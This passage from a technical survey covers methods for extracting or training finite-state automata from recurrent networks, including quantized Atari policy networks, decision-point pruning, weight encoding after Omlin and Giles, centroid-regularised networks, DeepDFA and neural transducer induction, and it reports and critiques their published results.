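A network that plays a video game chooses an action for each screen image, so both its memory and its inputs need to be made discrete. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) does this by changing the network itself. The method records the network's hidden states and the features it computes from each image, then trains two small networks to compress these vectors into codes of −1s, 0s and 1s and to reconstruct them. Inserting these small networks into the original restricts its hidden states and image features to those that a finite set of codes can represent. If performance drops, further training brings the action probabilities back towards those of the original network.

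Each distinct memory code becomes a state of a Moore machine, and each distinct image code becomes an input symbol. The last step is to minimise the machine. For six Atari games and one choice of code lengths, the results were:

| Game | Original score | Score with codes | States | States after minimising | Input symbols after minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
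| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine has a single input symbol, so it plays a fixed series of actions regardless of what is on the screen. Koul and colleagues say this is not obvious from watching it play. In Pong, the next state depends only on the input symbol, so they concluded that the policy needs no memory.

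The network with codes can lose behavior that is needed only in rare situations. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the network with codes did not press it and timed out. Scores are also only a rough guide to fidelity, because two policies can reach the same score with different actions.

### Which decisions matter

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the minimal machines very difficult to interpret because minimising had merged states whose screens looked quite different to a person. So they started from the large machines and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing an unbranched chain of states with a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the screen.

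They then tested whether each decision was useful. They removed the branches at a decision point one at a time, sent the machine down the most frequent branch instead, and kept the change if the score did not fall beyond a set threshold. The table covers four of their seven Atari games and two control tasks:

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after pruning | Minimal machine: states | Minimal machine: score |
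|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21, 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60, 60 | 4 | 60 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060, 3,080 | 9 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 | 11 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 8 | 7 | 2 | 500, 500 | 3 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9, 197.3 | 19 | 147 |

In all seven Atari games, the pruned machine could ignore the screen completely without losing points. One decision in Pong depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and either branch would have won. A map of the pixels that influenced this decision highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, so a reader could easily have mistaken the decision for strategy.

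One study thus describes a Pong policy that uses no memory, and the other describes one that can play without seeing the screen. Both descriptions fit because these versions of the games are deterministic. The same actions always produce the same screens, so the screen and the number of steps taken can each be inferred from the other.

Gaps in the transition table may also have contributed to the first description. Before minimising, Koul and colleagues' Pong machine had 380 states and 374 input symbols. That makes 142,120 combinations, and a deterministic game visits very few of them. The minimising algorithm can fill in the rest, so it can merge two states that choose the same action and never received the same input. Such merges would also explain why the minimal machine for Lunar Lander scored only 147, although minimising is supposed to preserve behaviour.

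Pruning reveals more about the game than about the network, because the pruned policy no longer responds to odd and even rounds as the original did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns more generally that an agent may act like the extracted machine without working that way internally.

The control tasks start from random positions, so a fixed series of actions would fail. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, the pruned machine is easy to understand. It mostly alternates between pushing left and right, switching according to the pole's speed and angle. The Lunar Lander machine kept 230 decision points, and Danesh and colleagues could not summarise it concisely. In randomised Atari games, different rounds had few states in common. They suggest that either the codes were inadequate or the network had stored many separate courses of play and followed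 whichever was closest.

Later work has applied the same technique to parts of agents. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) uses it on a network that chooses which of several readable programs to run next, and adjusts the code length to balance the machine's simplicity against its performance. The automata in *Automata from Agent Traces* can summarise only the agents' recorded steps.

### Tests with human readers

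Few studies have tested whether people understand extracted automata. Ghosh and Neider assume that smaller explanations are easier to read, as is common in this literature, but they did not test this on readers. Danesh and colleagues learned more from a simplified drawing of a 384-state machine than from an equivalent four-state machine, which suggests that the assumption does not always hold.

The closest experiments used other kinds of explanation. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), online participants predicted what a simulated car would do, first without an explanation and then with an explanation in one of four formats. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) had people guess a robot's next steering move from its camera view and a short logic program. The paper describes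 this experiment as minimal and recommends more rigorous ones. For *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 19 participants said which of four types of policy they found most interpretable, which measures preference rather than understanding. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to rate written explanations of search-and-rescue agents and to predict the agents' next moves.

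Asking readers to predict a DFA's output would be too easy a test of whether they understand it, because anyone who can follow arrows can trace a run. A better test would use questions that tracing one string cannot answer, such as whether the DFA accepts any string containing two consecutive 1s. It would compare readers who have the transition table with readers who have a formula or only a list of classified strings.

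## Putting rules into networks and training them to be discrete

Automata can also be translated into networks. Someone who already knows some of the rules can write them into a network before training it. One can also design a network whose states become discrete during training, which leaves much less to extract.

### Insert, refine, extract

*Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* divides the neural-symbolic cycle into insertion, refinement and extraction. Insertion turns known rules into a network's initial weights, and refinement trains the network on examples, which can correct rules that were wrong or incomplete. *The Connectionist Scientist Game* repeats the cycle by treating the extracted rules as hypotheses, reinserting them into the network and training it further.

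In *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles generated a random regular grammar and wrote both correct and incorrect rules for it into a recurrent network. They then trained the network, extracted an automaton from it, and compared the automaton with the inserted rules. Training had kept the correct rules and corrected the wrong ones.

Training a network can be useful even to someone who only wants rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that rules extracted from refined networks were better than rules from methods that revise symbolic rules directly. This is probably because training can change a weight slightly, while a symbolic method has to add or delete a whole condition.

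Each translation can also reduce accuracy. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) trained networks on two medical datasets, fitted a decision tree to each network's predictions, and turned the branches into if-then rules. They then built a second network that can apply only those rules. For breast cancer, accuracy fell from 94% to 89%, then rose to 92% when they removed three harmful rules. For diabetes, the corresponding figures were 77%, 72% and 73%. The second network follows its rules by construction, but the rules only approximate the first network. Removing rules to raise accuracy on the task may make that approximation worse.

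### One unit per state

Minsky's nets of on-off units can represent any DFA, but gradient training needs units whose output changes smoothly. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) shows how to write a DFA into a second-order network with smooth units.

The network has one unit for each state, plus one for the verdict. The unit for the current state should be close to 1 and the other state units close to 0. A single number H, the strength, sets all the weights:

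- Every unit has a constant input of −H/2, which keeps it off by default.
- If a symbol leads from state j to state i, the weight from unit j to unit i for that symbol is H.
- If a symbol leads out of state j, unit j has a weight of −H to itself for that symbol, which switches it off.
- The weight from unit j to the verdict unit is H if the symbol leads to an accepting state and −H if it doesn't.

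The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, turns each unit's total input into a value between 0 and 1. In the two-state DFA of the one-unit network, suppose A is at 1, B is at 0, and the network reads a 1. Unit B receives H − H/2 = H/2, and unit A receives −H − H/2 = −3H/2. With H = 8, B becomes 0.982 and A becomes 0.000006.

The value of B is not exactly 1, and such errors could build up over a long string. To see whether they do, consider a value x that passes from one unit to the next at each symbol, with no other input. Each step replaces x with 1/(1 + e^(H/2 − Hx)):

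| Symbols read | H = 3, starting high | H = 3, starting low | H = 8, starting high | H = 8, starting low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.289 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.613 | 0.387 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

Whether "on" and "off" stay distinct depends on the slope of the curve at its midpoint, which is H/4. If H is above 4, there are two stable values, and any value above 0.5 moves to the high one and any value below 0.5 to the low one. With H = 8, each step corrects most of the error, but with H = 3, "on" and "off" drift together until they are indistinguishable.

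In most automata, several states lead to the same state on the same symbol, so that state's unit adds up weak signals from several others. Suppose H = 8 and, in the worst case, a unit that should be off receives four signals as strong as its own. Over successive symbols, its value rises from 0.018 to 0.032, 0.048, 0.078, 0.182 and 0.862, so the network is no longer in a single state. A larger H prevents this by weakening these signals. Omlin and Giles prove that for any DFA, a large enough H makes the network classify strings of every length correctly.

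Omlin and Giles encoded a random 100-state DFA in a network with 101 units and at most 600 nonzero weights. They tested the network on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each, and it made no mistakes once H was above 6.3. In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), they found that random DFAs with 10, 100 and 1,000 states needed almost the same H, although the H needed grows with size for some extreme DFAs.

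The proof shows only that such weights exist, and Omlin and Giles do not claim that training can find them. The large weights that make a rule stable also make it harder for training to correct. With H = 8, each step multiplies a small error near the high value in the table by about 0.17. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, shrinks by the same factor for each step back through the string, so ten symbols back it is about 60 million times smaller.

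### Learned centroids

State-regularised networks do not need an automaton in advance. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, give the network a fixed number of centroids, which are points in the space of hidden states that training can move. (This is a different Wang from the one behind the k-means experiments.)

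At each symbol, the network computes a hidden vector as usual and then scores its similarity to every centroid. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the next hidden state is the weighted average of the centroids. Before applying softmax, the network divides the scores by a number called the temperature, which controls how strongly the weights favor the most similar centroid. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0 at a temperature of 0.25. As the temperature approaches 0, each new hidden state approaches a single centroid, and a network with no other memory becomes a DFA.

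Wang and colleagues tested this on the Tomita languages that an ordinary GRU could learn within an hour, which left out languages 5 and 6. For the other five, they recovered the smallest correct DFA every time. Each network had 50 centroids but used only as many as its DFA had states, so the limit on the number of states did not have to be exact.

These networks ran at a temperature of 1, so their states were still mixtures. To get the DFA, the researchers kept the most frequent transitions between the most likely centroids, as in k-means extraction. That works well when the weights are nearly all-or-nothing, as they were here, but the proof does not guarantee it at this temperature.

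On harder tasks, it matters a great deal whether the states are mixtures. The table shows error rates for deciding whether movie reviews are positive, with 10 centroids, and for recognising handwritten digits from pixels read one at a time, with 100 centroids. All its networks with centroids have "peepholes", which are extra connections from an LSTM's memory cell to its gates.

| Network | Reviews | Digits |
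|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| LSTM with peepholes | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| Centroids, weighted average | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Centroids, one at a time | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Centroids, one at a time, with random sampling | 11.0% | 6.7% |

The most accurate version is not discrete, because a weighted average of ten centroids can take a continuum of values. The memory cell is also continuous. Without the memory cell, error on the digits was 13.6% for a GRU and 31.9% for a simple recurrent network, and neither had converged after the same number of epochs. These are the kinds of network that the DFA proof covers.

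The memory cell also explains the method's best result. Wang and colleagues trained LSTMs on balanced brackets nested up to five deep and tested them on strings nested 10 to 20 deep. The ordinary LSTM misclassified 33.4% of strings of up to 100 symbols, while the LSTM with centroids and peepholes misclassified 0.1%. The latter's hidden state used two centroids, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Restricting the hidden state had led the network to store the nesting depth as a number in the cell, so it worked more like a counter machine than a DFA. A list of its hidden states would therefore leave out the depth.

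Centroids can also be hard to interpret. In a five-centroid network trained on the reviews, "loved" and "definitely" led to one centroid and "worst" and "terrible" to another. But "not", "or", "italian" and "never" all led to a third, and Wang and colleagues found only some of the centroids meaningful.

### An automaton that hardens as it learns

*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) trains a probabilistic automaton by gradient descent and gradually turns it into a DFA. As in a weighted automaton, each symbol has a matrix that multiplies the vector of state probabilities. A softmax with a temperature makes each row of the matrix a probability distribution. As the temperature falls, each row approaches a single 1 with 0s elsewhere, which represents an ordinary DFA transition.

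Training starts at a temperature of 1, because starting at a low temperature can prevent the network from learning. Each epoch multiplies the temperature by 0.999, so it is still about 0.82 after the maximum of 200 epochs. Umili and Capobianco observed that the soft and rounded automata already have the same accuracy at around 0.8. Most of the hardening must therefore come from growing differences between the scores. To extract the DFA, they set the temperature to 0.00001, a final rounding step that changes little, and minimise the result.

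The method recovered all seven Tomita languages with the correct number of states, even when 1% of the training labels were wrong. For language 5, it tolerated up to 15% wrong labels. Umili and Capobianco also compared four approaches on random DFAs with up to 30 states. Besides DeepDFA, they tested Weiss and colleagues' L* extraction from a trained LSTM or GRU, a SAT solver, which searches for the smallest DFA that fits every training label, and an earlier neural network of similar design to DeepDFA. The earlier network failed to finish within two hours on all but the smallest random DFAs, so the table leaves it out. It gives accuracy on the task, with the average number of states in brackets:

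| Target DFA | Wrong labels | DeepDFA | L* extraction | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 states, 2 symbols | none | 100% (8.0) | 99.9% (16.2) | 100% (7.8) |
| 20 states, 3 symbols | none | 99.9% (18.7) | 69.5% (389.6) | 100% (18.4) |
| 30 states, 3 symbols | none | 100% (28.0) | 61.7% (372.9) | out of memory |
| 10 states, 2 symbols | 1% | 93.6% (11.5) | 98.4% (131.5) | out of memory |
| 20 states, 3 symbols | 1% | 96.0% (34.9) | 66.2% (420.3) | out of memory |
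| 30 states, 3 symbols | 1% | 98.7% (55.1) | 60.4% (338.7) | out of memory |

The SAT solver has to find an automaton that matches every label, including the wrong ones, which is unworkable when many labels are wrong. DeepDFA can learn an automaton that doesn't match a few of the labels, because a few mismatches raise its training error only slightly.

The comparison with L* is less conclusive. The results do not include the accuracy of the LSTMs and GRUs, so L*'s low scores may come from the networks rather than the extraction. In the fourth row, L* extraction was more accurate than DeepDFA, although its automaton had over ten times as many states. The averages for DeepDFA and L* cover all ten runs with wrong labels but only the best five of ten with correct labels, which explains part of the apparent damage from wrong labels.

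The one important choice to make before training DeepDFA is the maximum number of states. For a 20-state target, DeepDFA worked best when this maximum was at least 70. The number of weights grows with the square of the maximum and in proportion to the size of the alphabet. With 100 states and an alphabet of 10,000 words, the matrices would have 100 million entries, so the method suits small alphabets.

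*Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2025) trains similar matrices but leaves them probabilistic, and reports that gradient descent recovered the original automata exactly. The training labels reflected each string's probability of acceptance, which can carry much more information than "accept" or "reject".

### Transducers for real words

Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, combine training for discreteness with extraction afterwards. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads. For example, it can turn "run" and the tags for third person, singular and present into "runs". The method has five steps:

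1. Align each input word with its output, so that every input symbol has a piece of output.
2. Train a simple recurrent network to predict each piece of output. A penalty discourages updates that stretch the distances between hidden states.
3. Record the hidden states on the training words and on artificial words, and group them with k-means.
4. If a cluster has conflicting transitions for the same symbol, split it with a classifier. Ignore transitions that are rarer than a threshold.
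5. Minimise the transducer.

The large weights of Omlin and Giles create separate stable states, while the penalty in step 2 moves hidden states closer together. If every update shrank the distances between hidden states, as in the one-unit network, the network would gradually lose information about the start of the string and could not track parity over long strings. This may matter less for word endings, and the penalty is only one part of the training objective.

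The main test was inflection in 22 languages. In every language except Swahili, the learned transducers beat OSTIA, an older algorithm that merges the states of a prefix tree whenever no training example contradicts the merge. On nine languages, they came within five percentage points of the accuracy of transducers handwritten by linguistics students, and on two of these they matched it. Writing one by hand takes an expert about 40 hours. For Cebuano, the learned and handwritten transducers were both 86.5% accurate, but the learned one had 280 states and the handwritten one 30.

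The method did much worse at turning spelling into pronunciation. Its accuracy ranged from 5.7% for Korean to 59.8% for Romanian, though it still beat OSTIA on all 15 languages. One reason for the low accuracy is that a letter's pronunciation often depends on what follows. The c in "cat" and the c in "cent" sound different, but the network has to output a sound for the c before it reads the next letter. A transducer could delay its output until it has read that letter, but the alignment in step 1 doesn't allow this. The method was the most accurate at modernising old spellings for four of seven languages.

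The choices made before extraction include the number of clusters, the splitting threshold and the type of classifier. Ginn and colleagues tuned these with up to 100 trial extractions per language, after up to 50 training runs for the network. They compared the transducers with each other but not with the networks they were extracted from, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost in the conversion.

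### When to make the states discrete

Umili and Capobianco argue for training networks to be discrete, because an automaton extracted afterwards may not represent the network. One of the k-means automata, for example, disagreed with its network on almost every long string. This mismatch cannot occur if the trained model is itself a DFA.

But this advantage applies only if people use the discrete model itself. The most accurate state-regularised networks use mixtures of centroids and a continuous memory cell, so an automaton built from their centroids can be as unfaithful as any other extracted automaton. Making an existing network discrete can also change its behaviour, as it did for the network that played Breakout.

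But there is also good evidence that continuous training finds solutions that discrete search misses. OSTIA and the SAT solver search for discrete machines directly, and both did badly on noisy or irregular data. DeepDFA itself depends on a continuous phase, since it has to start at a high temperature and needs many more states during training than the final automaton has. Ordinary networks can also merge redundant states if training continues after they reach perfect accuracy, so fixing the states too early could preserve some that would otherwise have merged.

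Forcing a choice early can also discard information. The centroid networks that picked one state at a time made more errors than those that averaged. Umili and Capobianco found a similar effect when they added random noise to the input symbols. A version of DeepDFA that reads a probability for each symbol lost accuracy more gradually than the SAT solver, which needed each noisy input rounded to the nearest symbol.

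These results favour a continuous search even when the goal is a discrete machine. They are weaker evidence on whether to harden the states during training or round them afterwards. Testing that would require training the same network with and without a falling temperature, rounding both, and comparing the automata. The closest comparison is between DeepDFA and the earlier network that ran out of time, which has no discrete activations. The two also differ in other ways, so the temperature may not be the only cause of their different results.

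Extracting an automaton after training is the right choice when the goal is to explain the decisions of a network already in use, because a discrete replacement's rules would explain only its own decisions. It is also the right choice when the architecture can't be changed or only the network's outputs are available.

Discrete training makes more sense when there is no network to explain yet, the alphabet is small, and a few dozen states could plausibly suffice. If all the labels are correct and the target has up to about 20 states, a SAT solver may be enough. If some labels are wrong, DeepDFA is the better choice, with its maximum number of states set several times higher than the expected number. If people already know some of the transitions, they can write them into the network before training, with a strength low enough for training to correct them.

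A continuous model is preferable when the task involves counting, gradual evidence or probabilities that matter in themselves. In the centroid networks, picking one state at a time instead of averaging added about two percentage points of error on reviews and three to six on digits. Anyone unsure whether discrete states will work for a task can train both versions and compare their errors before choosing.
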